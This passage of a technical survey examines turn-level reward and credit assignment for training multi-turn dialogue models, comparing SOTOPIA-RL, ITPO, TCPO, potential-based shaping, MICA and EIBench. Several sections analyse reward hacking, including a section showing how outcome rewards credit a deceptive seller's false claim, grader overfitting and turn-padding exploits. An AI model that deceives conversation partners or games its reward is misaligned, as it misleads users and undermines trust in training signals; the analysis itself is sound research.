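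But the last column doesn't fit this explanation. When the reward models only had to pick replies, proportional shares did best and the full method came close to the bottom. If the proportional reward model can recognise good replies, its weak result after GRPO must be partly due to how the policy learns from it. The ranking of the four methods therefore doesn't hold for dividing credit in general. The uniform result is also hard to interpret, because the paper defines the uniform reward as $G$ in one place and as $G$ divided by the number of utterances in another. The second version would favour short conversations.

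#### Relationship and knowledge

SOTOPIA also scores conversations on other dimensions. Yu and colleagues divided three of the scores in the same way: achieving the goal, maintaining the relationship and gaining knowledge. They rescaled each to between 0 and 1 and took the average,

$$r_t = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(r_{t,\text{goal}} + r_{t,\text{relationship}} + r_{t,\text{knowledge}}\right)$$

This raised the goal score from 7.21 to 7.81. Rewarding the relationship alone gave a goal score of 7.24, as good as rewarding the goal itself, perhaps because agents on friendly terms concede more to each other. But doubling the weight of any one dimension lowered the goal score to between 7.05 and 7.41, and adding believability as a fourth dimension lowered it to 6.30, below the score from imitation.

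GPT-4o rated the importance of the utterances, scored the training conversations and graded the trained policies, so a policy could have learned to score well only when GPT-4o was the grader. Yu and colleagues therefore repeated the grading with four other language models, and all four ranked the full method above the goal-only reward and the goal-only reward above imitation. When the conversation partner was varied, the full method outperformed imitation with all five partners, but the goal-only reward did worse than imitation with two of them.

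Human graders were much less impressed by the additional dimensions.

| Policy | GPT-4o's goal score | Human goal score |
|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π, an earlier method | 6.84 | 5.41 |
| Direct attribution, goal only | 7.21 | 5.80 |
| Direct attribution, three dimensions | 7.81 | 5.89 |

Moving from the earlier method to direct attribution raises GPT-4o's scores by 0.37 points and human scores by 0.39. The additional dimensions add 0.60 to GPT-4o's scores and 0.09 to human scores. The human scores come from only 28 conversations per policy, too few to distinguish a gain of 0.09 from none. Length may explain part of the disagreement, since the full method's utterances average 77 words, compared with 52 for the goal-only reward and 37 for imitation. GPT-4o may rate a long, considerate reply as progress when a person would not.

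#### The value of hindsight

The clearest result in *SOTOPIA-RL* is that the trained policy did better when the labelling model saw the whole conversation. It scored 7.81 when GPT-4o rated utterances this way, but 6.69, slightly below imitation, when GPT-4o rated each utterance from only the conversation up to that point. The rest of the training was the same. The value of an offer depends on how the other side responds, and a judge that hasn't seen the response has to guess. In the running example, a judge at turn 1 could object that nobody asked for a booking, but could not know that the train arrives too late, because that only becomes clear later in the conversation.

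GPT-4o's hindsight labels also agree fairly well with human ratings. Four annotators rated every utterance in 20 conversations. The correlation between GPT-4o and each annotator ranged from 0.64 to 0.77, while the annotators' correlations with one another ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. Weaker models gave similar labels, with correlations above 0.7, so an expensive judge may not be necessary.

### Dividing the score without a judge

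Implicit turn-wise policy optimization (ITPO), which Wang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, uses only outcome rewards to learn how to divide the final score among turns. It does this with an implicit process reward model. A process reward model scores the steps towards a result as well as the result, and an implicit one derives those scores from a language model's probabilities, so nobody has to label the steps.

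The method starts with two identical copies of a language model. One copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, stays frozen. Training changes the other, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for each token (a word or part of a word) is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities:

$$r = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\text{token} \mid \text{conversation so far})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token} \mid \text{conversation so far})}$$

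The constant $\beta$ sets the scale of the reward. If the trained copy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the frozen copy gives it 0.1, the reward is about $1.1\beta$. If the two probabilities are equal, the reward is zero.

Adding up these rewards over the whole conversation gives a total $S$. A sigmoid turns $S$ into a prediction $\sigma(S)$ of the outcome, and training minimises

$$-\left[R \log \sigma(S) + (1 - R)\log(1 - \sigma(S))\right]$$

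To predict outcomes well, the trained copy has to raise the probability of text from successful conversations and lower the probability of text from failed ones. This is essentially Su and colleagues' 2015 idea, with a language model in place of the recurrent network and a different loss. The method still assumes that similar turns deserve similar shares, but a language model is far better at identifying which turns are similar.

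Token rewards are very noisy. When Wang and colleagues tracked them during training, the reward for the same word, such as "please", kept changing. They therefore add up the rewards within each turn to get a turn score $S_k$, which is much steadier. In one maths tutoring conversation, the first reply, in which the system clarified what the student was asking, had the highest score from the 20th training step onwards.

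The scale of the turn scores still drifts as training goes on. A normalised version of ITPO fixes this by using the scores only to decide each turn's share of the actual outcome:

$$\tilde r_k = R \cdot \frac{\exp(S_k/\eta)}{\sum_j \exp(S_j/\eta)}$$

The fraction is a softmax, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Suppose four turns have scores of 2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and the outcome is 0.8. With the temperature $\eta$ at 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 1.65, 1.65 and 2.72. The shares are 55%, 12%, 12% and 20%, and the rewards are about 0.44, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.16. The raw scores add up to 4, which would predict an outcome of 0.98, but the normalised rewards add up to the actual 0.8.

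A lower temperature concentrates the reward. At 0.4, the value used in the experiments, the same scores give rewards of 0.71, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.06. As the temperature approaches zero, the whole reward goes to one turn, as in Yu and colleagues' single-utterance method, and a very high temperature gives an equal split.

#### Results on three tasks

Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to talk to a simulated user in three settings. In maths tutoring, the student reveals the problem gradually, and the measure is the accuracy of the final answer. In document writing, the user has a target article in mind, and the measure is the draft's BLEU overlap with it. In medical consultation, the patient describes symptoms vaguely, and a judge scores the diagnosis and advice. Conversations have at most five or six turns. The table gives results with GRPO, all out of 100.

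| How the outcome reaches the turns | Maths | Writing | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 25.8 | 25.0 | 25.5 |
| Whole outcome for every turn | 26.4 | 39.3 | 66.4 |
| Random shares | 26.6 | 38.5 | 62.0 |
| Shares from a judge | 30.6 | 42.5 | 63.1 |
| Implicit rewards for each token | 30.2 | 39.5 | 56.4 |
| ITPO | 26.4 | 44.6 | 67.6 |
| ITPO, normalised | 31.1 | 42.8 | 71.7 |

The normalised version beat the undivided outcome by 3 to 5 points on all three tasks. Random shares did no better than the undivided outcome, so varying the rewards across turns doesn't help by itself. With GRPO, the normalised version's advantage over the judge is clear only on the medical task, but with RLOO, a similar algorithm that also uses other rollouts as the baseline, it was 2.5 to 3.6 points on every task. Normalisation mattered more with PPO, whose critic has to predict the rewards. It raised the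 medical score from 58.4 to 62.4, while the raw turn scores gave no improvement over the outcome reward. Unlike the normalised version, the raw version also needed the outcome reward alongside its turn scores to learn reliably.

Wang and colleagues' headline figures are larger than these. For tutoring with RLOO, they report a 34% improvement over using the undivided outcome, but their score deducts about 5 points per thousand tokens written. Accuracy rose from 29.1% to 32.5%, and the rest of the gain came from the model writing less than half as much.

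#### Agreement with experts

To test the division directly, three experts chose the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations and settled their disagreements by discussion. The normalised turn scores matched 48 of these 64 choices, the raw scores matched 47, and random choice would match about 16. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58.

This is better evidence than a low global loss, because it concerns individual turns. It also weakens the case against judges. The judge that did worse than ITPO in training was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which Wang and colleagues chose because a stronger one would have been too slow and expensive to call throughout training. Gemini's agreement with the experts suggests that a better judge might have matched or beaten ITPO. Labelling conversations once, in advance, as Yu and colleagues do, would avoid most of the expense, though the labelled conversations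 would then come from an older policy.

The experts chose replies by their quality, while ITPO estimates how much a reply contributed to the outcome. In tutoring or writing the two usually coincide, but a conversation can fail despite a good reply or succeed because of a bad one.

### A good turn in a failed conversation

Ideally, the correct hotel booking at turn 7 of the running example would earn about what it earns in a successful conversation.

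LLM-GELI can do this in principle, because its shares can be negative. If the user rates the conversation at 40 out of 100, o3-mini might give 30 to the hotel booking, −20 to the train booking and 30 to everything else. Whether it does depends on how o3-mini interprets the conversation.

Multiplying by the outcome, as Yu and colleagues do, makes this harder. A crucial hotel turn in a conversation with a goal score of 2 gets 2, while a fairly unimportant remark ($A = 1/3$) in a conversation that scores 9 gets 3. Yu and colleagues intend the smaller reward because they think contributions to failed conversations should count, but for less. The method also can't give the premature booking a negative reward, so it can assign blame only by withholding credit.

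The damage is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because GRPO compares candidate replies to the same history. After a premature booking, the reward model may predict a poor outcome whatever the system says next, but it can still score a suitable hotel above an unsuitable one. The full three-dimension method, which rescales the rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, may avoid the problem altogether. If it rescales within each conversation, which is one way to read the published formula, $G$ cancels out and the hotel turn gets a reward of 1. The outcome would then affect the reward only through GPT-4o's importance ratings. If it rescales across the whole dataset, $G$ still affects the reward.

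Normalised ITPO does worst here. When $R = 0$, every turn gets zero, however good it was. In one of Wang and colleagues' published examples, a writing conversation scored 0.09. The best reply was a usable draft with a few minor errors, and the worst invented meaningless financial terms. Even if the softmax ranks these two correctly, the scores of all the turns must add up to 0.09, so the good draft scores low compared with the same turn in more successful rollouts. The raw turn scores don't have this limit because they depend on what the reward model has learned from many conversations. A turn of a kind that usually leads to success can therefore have a positive score in a conversation that fails.

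### A misleading claim that wins a negotiation

Yu and colleagues argue that an utterance's quality is only loosely related to its effect on the result, because a misleading claim in a negotiation can secure a better outcome. For example, a seller might falsely say that another buyer is waiting, and the buyer might then agree to the full price.

Under $r_t = G \cdot A$, the lie earns close to the maximum because the goal score is high, the lie decided the negotiation, and the prompt tells GPT-4o to rate how critical an utterance was and ignore its quality. The relationship score would reduce the reward only if the buyer found out or became suspicious. LLM-GELI divides the score according to how the listener felt, so it would credit the lie if the buyer left happy, and more so if it were also given a description of the buyer's smile. ITPO does not measure honesty. If such claims tend to precede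 high outcomes, the trained copy assigns them higher probability, and their turn scores rise.

In a sense, all three methods get this right, since the claim did win the negotiation. The fault is in the outcome score, which counts a sale by deception as a full success, and dividing that score differently can't correct it. The solution is either to lower the outcome score when the agent deceives its partner or to give the turn a separate honesty score that the result can't outweigh, for example through a gate.

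SOTOPIA scores keeping secrets and following social rules, both from −10 to 0, but Yu and colleagues left these scores out of the reward. Across all 90 scenarios, the score for social rules hardly changed after training (−0.06 for imitation and −0.08 for the full method), while the score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61. Both averages are close to zero, so serious leaks were probably rare. Yu and colleagues also tested their policy for toxic language and moral judgement and found no deterioration. Neither test involves deceiving a conversation partner, however, and they acknowledge that current tests may miss manipulative behaviour.

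## Rewarding the change a turn makes

In the running example, the system books a suitable hotel at turn 7 and says goodbye at turn 8. The task is half complete after turn 7 and still half complete after turn 8, so a reward equal to the completed share would give both turns 0.5, although the goodbye achieved nothing. Dividing a final score among the turns is one way to find out which of them mattered. If a program can measure progress after every turn, it is simpler to subtract the previous measurement from the new one. The hotel booking then earns 0.5 and the goodbye earns 0.

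### Scores and credit

*TCPO* (Liao, Chen and Tang, 2026) distinguishes a score, which measures the quality of the current output, from credit, which measures what the latest turn contributed. It studies models that answer a maths or programming problem, receive a score from an automatic checker and try again. Suppose four attempts score 0.4, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.8. If the scores are the rewards, the last attempt earns twice as much as the first, though it only repaired what the third had broken. Rewarding the change in score would give +0.4, +0.4, −0.5 and +0.5. *TCPO* instead rewards only improvement on the best earlier score, which gives 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0. After a success, later attempts receive a bonus for preserving it and a penalty for spoiling it.

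An attempt that improves nothing may still help a later attempt succeed. The program therefore takes the best score that followed such an attempt and compares it with the scores that followed similar attempts in other rollouts. If the policy gave its own reply an unusually low probability, the program also samples eight alternative replies from the same point and compares their scores with the original's.

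Liao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward. The table shows the percentage of problems that at least one of eight rollouts answered correctly at any turn.

| Reward for a turn | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the whole rollout | 56.6 | 27.9 |
| Its score | 59.0 | 30.3 |
| Change from the previous score | 59.8 | 30.4 |
| Comparison with the best score so far | 62.2 | 31.5 |
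| The same, plus credit for later success | 63.4 | 31.7 |
| Full TCPO, with alternative replies | 65.2 | 32.2 |

Replacing scores with plain changes added only 0.8 and 0.1 points, so the choice of comparison mattered more in this test. The measure also suits TCPO because it counts a problem as solved even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. A better earlier turn doesn't help a traveller who ends up with the wrong ticket. Liao and colleagues also tested an agent that operates apps, but didn't test conversations with users.

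### A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged

Suppose booking a train requires five details, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.2 each time the user confirms one. A policy can earn 1 point by getting all five confirmed, or by asking "Wednesday, right?" five times. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) recounts a well-known case of this mistake in reinforcement learning. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

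Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe from this. Let $\Phi(s)$ be a potential, a number attached to each state that says how close it is to the goal. The shaping reward for a turn that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding $F$ to the ordinary reward leaves the best policy unchanged, whatever the potential. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any other added reward except a rescaling of the original can make a worse policy optimal.

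The proof of the first part is a sum in which almost everything cancels. Let $s_t$ be the state before turn $t$, and $s_{T+1}$ the state in which the conversation ends. For three turns, the discounted shaping rewards are

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_3) - \gamma\Phi(s_2)] + [\gamma^3\Phi(s_4) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_3)]$$

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For $T$ turns, what remains is

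$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of every conversation, only $-\Phi(s_1)$ remains. The starting state is fixed before the policy acts, so every policy's return falls by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change. Similarly, the return from any later turn $t$ falls by $\Phi(s_t)$ whichever action the policy takes there, so the ranking of actions doesn't change either.

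Now let the potential be the share of the five details that the user has confirmed. The table shows the rewards, without discounting, for conversations that end at turn 6.

| Turn | Flat bonus, same detail each time | Potential, same detail each time | Potential, new detail each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 5, each | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 6 (end) | 0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

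Repetition earns nothing, and with a discount of 0.95 it loses 0.01 per turn. The good conversation also ends with a total of zero, before the ordinary reward for booking the train is added. The benefit is timing, since a DQN learner receives a reward at turn 2 for confirming something new, without waiting for the final reward.

The shaping rewards are therefore best understood as a head start. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proved that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them that uses the potential as its initial predictions. Klassen points out that the best potential is the return an ideal policy would get from each state, because the learner then has almost nothing left to learn.

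Potential-based shaping helps only when the update treats turns separately, so an algorithm that uses only the total of each rollout doesn't benefit. In GRPO's basic form, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s_1)$ from the total of every rollout with the same start, and subtracting the group's average cancels this change.

### The conditions

The shaping reward must use the same discount as the return. Designers often leave out $\gamma$ and reward the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) splits the correct reward in a way that shows the plain difference equals the correct reward plus $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$. With a discount of 0.95 and all five details confirmed, the extra term adds 0.05 for every further turn. The policy can gain by delaying the end of the conversation, because the final deduction is then discounted more.

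The potential must also be zero when the conversation ends. Each turn's shaping reward subtracts the potential added at the turn before, as *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, but no turn follows the last one to subtract its potential. A nonzero final potential therefore stays in the return, and because the policy influences where the conversation ends, this changes the policy's goal. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes this bias for any learner with a limited number of steps.

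Conversations that hit a turn limit need the same treatment. In the navigation task of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, the limit was 324 steps, and discounting over that many steps makes the leftover potential tiny. But after eight turns with a discount factor of 0.95, about two thirds of it remains.

This condition conflicts with one purpose of partial credit. If the final potential is the share of the task completed, keeping it in the return gives a conversation that gets the hotel right and the train wrong a higher return than one that gets both wrong. Setting it to zero makes their returns equal. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that with a final potential of zero, all failed attempts have the same return when only reaching the goal earns reward, and its method keeps the final potentials for that reason. A designer has to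 choose between crediting incomplete tasks and leaving the original goal unchanged.

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on a 2012 result that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes during training, as it does when a model learns it. They retrain their potential from a vision-language model's preferences between images, then recalculate the shaping rewards of stored experience. But the result doesn't cover every changing reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that a later attempt to convert arbitrary extra rewards into changing potentials can alter the best policy.

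Two extensions make the theorem fit dialogue. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the potential can depend on the whole history instead of just the latest state. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), the theorem also holds when the learner sees only part of the state, as it always does in dialogue.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem covers only which policy is best, not what an agent learns first. In the same navigation task, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. An agent halfway to the goal gets at most 0.12 for a step forward. If it steps into lava and dies, it gets a shaping reward of 0.5 because the potential jumps from −0.5 to 0. The shaping rewards over a whole episode still add up to the same total for death and for success, but an agent that gives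 too much weight to the next reward will learn to step into the lava. The equivalent in dialogue would be rewarding the system when an annoyed user hangs up.

Positive potentials have the opposite problem, because the largest deduction comes on the last turn of a successful conversation. Müller and Kudenko cap their potential at 0.9 when the reward for success is 1, so that finishing always brings a net gain.

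### Does the domain-act-slot reward pass?

Hou and colleagues' bonus for domain, act and slot fails the test because it is never subtracted later. If every turn earns a bonus of 0.9, a successful conversation of $T$ turns returns $80 - T + 0.9T$, or $80 - 0.1T$. Ten needless turns then lower the return by 1 point instead of 10.

Even so, DQN's conversations became shorter with the strictest version of the reward. Discounting may explain part of this, since it makes earlier success worth more. The policy also failed less often, and failed conversations tend to be long. So the lack of a guarantee caused no visible harm here, but the shorter conversations were found in only one simulator and are not inherent to the reward.

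A simple repair, which Hou and colleagues didn't try, is to use the score of the system's last turn as the potential. This is possible because the conversation so far includes that turn. The shaping reward is then the new turn's discounted score minus the previous turn's score. At any point in the conversation, the amount subtracted is the same for every possible action, so the reward still ranks the actions as before, and padding no longer gives an advantage.

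Rewards without the guarantee can work well. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write bonuses for reaching subgoals and revise them after short training runs. On a puzzle that requires finding a key and opening a door, success rose from 2.3% without any bonus to 97.6%. They note that an agent can't accumulate a one-time bonus by repeating the subgoal, though the bonus can still change which course of action is best.

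### MICA: measuring the user's distance from feeling supported

Emotional support has no slots to count, so the potential has to describe the user's state. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) takes its potential from EMPA, a test environment in which one language model plays a person in distress and another judges each reply. The user's state has three coordinates, each measuring how much of one kind of empathy the user still needs. Cognitive empathy means understanding the person's situation, affective empathy means soothing their feelings, and proactive empathy means helping them to act. At the origin, all three needs are met.

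After each reply, the judge supplies three numbers that shift the state. The distance from the origin is

$$\phi = \sqrt{x^2 + y^2 + z^2}$$

and the *incremental distance reward* is the reduction in that distance, $r_t = \phi_{t-1} - \phi_t$. Suppose a user starts at (−3, −6, −6), at a distance of 9. A reply that the judge scores (1, 2, 2) moves the user to (−2, −4, −4), at a distance of 6, and earns 3. A reply scored (3, 0, 0) shifts the state just as far, but it meets only the need to be understood, which was the smallest of the three. The new distance is about 8.5 and the reward is 0.5.

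Zhang and colleagues compared this with an *absolute distance reward*, based on the distance after the turn. Under the absolute reward, a reply that reduces a desperate user's distance from 9 to 6 scores worse than one that increases a contented user's distance from 1 to 2, because the score mostly reflects earlier turns.

#### The mixed advantage

For every scenario, the policy produces four rollouts. Their conversations diverge after the first reply, so the program can't compare alternative replies to the same user message. MICA combines two rougher comparisons instead:

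$$A = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{G_t - \mu_t}{\sigma_t} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{r_t - \mu}{\sigma}$$

The first half compares the return from turn $t$, with a discount of 0.95, with the returns from the same turn number in the other rollouts, because returns vary systematically with the turn number. The second half compares the immediate reward with those of all turns in all four rollouts, because immediate rewards do not vary in this way.

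#### Results

Zhang and colleagues trained four Qwen models on 727 scenarios and tested them on 30 others, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as both user and judge. The table gives EMPA scores, and each trained model's score is based on three runs. REINFORCE++ is an algorithm that doesn't use a critic. The version used here compares each turn's immediate reward with rewards across the whole training batch.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | MICA |
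|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

The GRPO column is a good control because it uses the same rewards from the judge but adds them up over the conversation, so the update doesn't distinguish between turns. Distinguishing between them raised the largest model's score by 10.6 points over GRPO, of which rewarding turns separately with REINFORCE++ already gave 4.7. The largest model passed 26.3 of the 30 cases on average, up from 19 before training and 21 with GRPO. Gains on two other tests of emotional intelligence were small, at 1.7 points each for that model.

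The reward ablation used Qwen3-8B, which scores 13.3 untrained and 41.5 with full MICA.

| Comparison used | Absolute distance | Reduction in distance |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rewards, across all turns | 18.2 | 38.5 |
| Returns, at the same turn number | 31.5 | 34.0 |

With immediate rewards, basing the reward on the change in distance to the target, instead of on the distance itself, more than doubled the score. Users tend to be closer to the target late in a conversation, so a reward based on distance alone makes late turns look good just because they are late. Comparing returns at the same turn number removes most of that trend, and switching to change then adds only 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues report both 34.0 and 36.1 for what appears to be the same combination, so a 2.5-point gap means little.

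The turn-level signal may be coarser than these gains suggest. In a published 12-turn conversation about learning to park, the judge gave 11 replies the same score, (1, 1, 1). Changing the judge used in training made little difference. Each model's EMPA scores varied by at most 2.7 points across three judges.

### Does the mixed advantage keep the guarantee?

The theorem ensures that an added reward doesn't change an existing goal, but MICA has no other reward to define one. If the potential were zero at the end of every conversation, as the theorem requires, the rewards would add up to the same total for every conversation and the policy would have nothing to optimize. Without discounting, MICA's rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance. They are therefore a graded outcome reward split across turns, and the relevant question is whether training still aims to minimize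 the final distance.

It does so only roughly, because the reward has no $\gamma$ while the returns use a discount of 0.95. Since the potential is minus the distance, the mismatch adds a penalty of 5% of the remaining distance at every turn. This favours quick comfort over slower help that ends in the same place.

The half of the advantage that uses immediate rewards departs further from the goal. Suppose a user is at distance 6. A difficult question raises the distance to 7, and the talk that follows brings it down to 3. Reassurance brings it to 5 and then to 4. Counted from the first turn, the question has the higher return, 2.8 against 1.95, but its immediate reward is −1, while reassurance gets +1. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes more generally that single steps can earn positive shaping rewards even in a loop that leads nowhere.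 The rewards in such a loop cancel when summed, but an update that uses only immediate rewards never sums them, so it can still reinforce those steps.

Zhang and colleagues prove only that the mixture varies no more than either half does, and they chose the weights by experiment. Over five runs per setting, the 7-billion-parameter model passed an average of 9.0 cases with equal weights, 8.4 with returns alone and 8.0 with immediate rewards alone. Including immediate rewards gives a clearer signal but makes the policy somewhat more short-sighted. The conversation lengths fit this idea, growing from an average of 26.9 to 32.3 turns as the weight moved from immediate rewards to returns.

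### Credit from the simulator's own updates

A user simulator that tracks the user's mood can supply turn credit without a separate judge. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, built 2,222 scenarios around this idea in June 2026. After each reply, the simulator updates two numbers between 0 and 100, the user's negative emotion $a$ and the state of the relationship $t$. The turn reward is

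$$r = \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{-\Delta a}{100} + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\Delta t}{100}$$

which is the plain change in the potential $(t - a)/200$. A separate outcome reward compares the final state with a realistic good ending and a realistic bad one for that scenario.

Adding the turn rewards directly to GRPO's advantage would count the outcome twice, since the changes add up to the total improvement. So Zhu and colleagues first subtract each rollout's average turn reward. Turn rewards of 0.10, −0.02 and 0.04 become 0.06, −0.06 and 0, and a weight of 15 brings them to about the scale of the outcome advantage. The adjustments within a rollout add up to zero, so they move credit between turns without raising the rollout's overall credit. This property is weaker than the theorem's, because a turn that helps only later still gets no credit for that help.

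On a scale from −100 to 100, the method raised Qwen3-8B's score from −22.4 to +22.4. The model scored +10.0 without subtracting the average and −4.9 without turn rewards. The trained model scored +16.6 with a simulator from a different developer, so it had not merely adapted to one simulator. The choice of simulator does affect rankings. The model underlying each of the two simulators ranked at least eight places higher with that simulator than with the other.

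### Credit as a change in estimated value

The ideal potential is the return a good policy can still expect. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) estimates something close to it for agents that search documents. After each search or page view, a frozen language model calculates the probability of the correct answer, given everything found so far. The gap $d$ is the average negative log-probability of that answer, plus a small constant. A step that shrinks the gap from $d$ to $d'$ receives a reward of $\log(d/d')$, so halving the gap gives 0.69 whatever its size.

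When these rewards are added up, the intermediate values cancel, as they do with Ng and colleagues' shaping rewards, so redundant searches can't inflate the total. But a search may list a page that the agent doesn't open until later, so TRACE averages the changes over three steps, giving later ones less weight. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this gives up exact cancellation to credit delayed effects. On the BrowseComp-Plus search benchmark, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 7.2 untrained, 30.0 with GRPO and 35.6 with TRACE, in single training runs.

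Nobody has reported using the method on conversations with users, though it would suit conversations where the trainer knows the right result. In the running example, the user's answer to "When do you need to arrive?" would make the right train much easier to predict, so the question would earn credit immediately.

### Whose goal is protected?

The main objection to relying on the theorem is that it guarantees only that shaping preserves the stated goal, which may not be what the user needs. If the outcome reward gives full credit to a premature booking that happens to suit the user, perfect shaping only helps the policy learn premature booking sooner.

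EIBench's "defense" scenarios are harder. The user presses the model to give way, and the model should stay firm while calming the user down. All 15 models that Zhu and colleagues tested left the user worse off than at the start. Their training method raised Qwen3-8B's score on these scenarios from −21.4 to +0.2. But the score measures only emotion and relationship, so it can't show whether the trained model held firm or learned to give in gracefully.

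The guarantee reduces what a designer has to get right. If the shaping reward meets the conditions, errors in the potential slow training but have no other long-run effect, which is why Müller and Kudenko can use a small, inaccurate model to supply the potential. The designer can then concentrate on the outcome reward. With an unconstrained turn reward, a mistake in either the turn reward or the outcome reward can change what the policy learns to do.

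This is a good reason to prefer potentials, but it assumes that training continues until the policy is close to optimal and that the outcome reward comes from somewhere other than the potential. In MICA and EIBench, both come from the same simulated user state. When Zhu and colleagues asked people to compare the 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, while the two simulators had ranked it fourth and fifth. The annotators seem to have liked its habit of putting itself on the user's side, with phrases such as "let's figure this out together". A policy trained on the simulators' updates would get little credit for learning this habit, either at individual turns or at the end.

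## From turn-level rewards to policy updates

The algorithm converts turn-level rewards into advantages before using them to update the policy, and the same rewards can produce different behavior depending on the conversion. Results can also depend on the update rule, as when Hou and colleagues' strictest bonus helped DQN but hurt PPO.

### Three advantages from the same rewards

Suppose GRPO generates $N$ rollouts from the same start, and $r_{i,t}$ is the reward for turn $t$ of rollout $i$. The *whole-conversation advantage* compares the rollouts' total rewards $R_i$ and gives every turn in a rollout the same value:

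$$A_i^{\text{whole}} = R_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} R_j$$

The *return advantage* counts only the rewards from the current turn onward, $G_{i,t}$, and compares them with the returns from the same turn number in the other rollouts:

$$A_{i,t}^{\text{return}} = G_{i,t} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} G_{j,t}$$

The *own-reward advantage* ignores the future and compares the turn's reward with $\bar r$, the average over all turns of all rollouts:

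$$A_{i,t}^{\text{own}} = r_{i,t} - \bar r$$

GRPO usually divides by a standard deviation as well, which changes the size of an advantage but not its sign.

Rollouts A and B each have three turns. A earns rewards of 1, 0, 0, and B earns 0, 0, 1. Without discounting, the advantages are as follows.

| Advantage | Rollout A | Rollout B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Return | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, +0.5, +0.5 |
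| Own reward | +0.67, −0.33, −0.33 | −0.33, −0.33, +0.67 |

The totals are equal, so the whole-conversation advantage provides no training signal. The other two advantages have opposite signs for B's middle turn. If the system used that turn to ask "When do you need to arrive?" and then booked the right train, the question helped it succeed, and the return advantage correctly reinforces it. The own-reward advantage of −1/3 makes the question less likely because the question earned no reward at the time.

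A pointless "anything else?" in that position would get the same +0.5 return advantage, since every turn before a reward gets credit for it. Training can distinguish the turns that helped only by averaging over many rollouts.

Basic GRPO uses the whole-conversation advantage. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) uses discounted returns, and MICA averages two advantages, one based on the return and one based on the turn's own reward.

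### Why turn numbers are a poor basis for comparison

When GRPO trains a model on maths problems, it compares several answers to the same question. In a conversation, only the model's first replies can be compared this way, because different replies lead the user to respond differently. By turn 3, the model may be booking a hotel in one rollout and still booking a train in another.

Rollout A shows the harm. If the user wanted only one booking and A made it at turn 1, no more reward was available. A's last two turns still get −0.5 because B had not yet made its booking at that point.

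A fair baseline would be the policy's average return from this point in the conversation. In A, that return is 0 after the booking, so the later turns should get an advantage of 0. In B, suppose the policy gets the booking right 40% of the time from the point just before the question and 80% of the time from the point just after it. The question should then get an advantage of +0.4. The algorithm has to estimate these percentages, and each way of estimating them has drawbacks.

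### Turn rewards in GRPO and PPO

Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic comparison in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, which extends their 2025 workshop paper, *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Turn-Level Reward Design*. They trained search agents with an outcome reward alone, with turn rewards merged into the final score, or with separate rewards for each turn.

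Their version of GRPO samples $G$ replies from the same state at every turn except the last, so each reply competes only with alternatives to itself. The advantage for turn $k$ of $K$ is

$$A_k = \sum_{l=k}^{K-1} \alpha^{\,l-k} A^I_l + \alpha^{K-k} A^O$$

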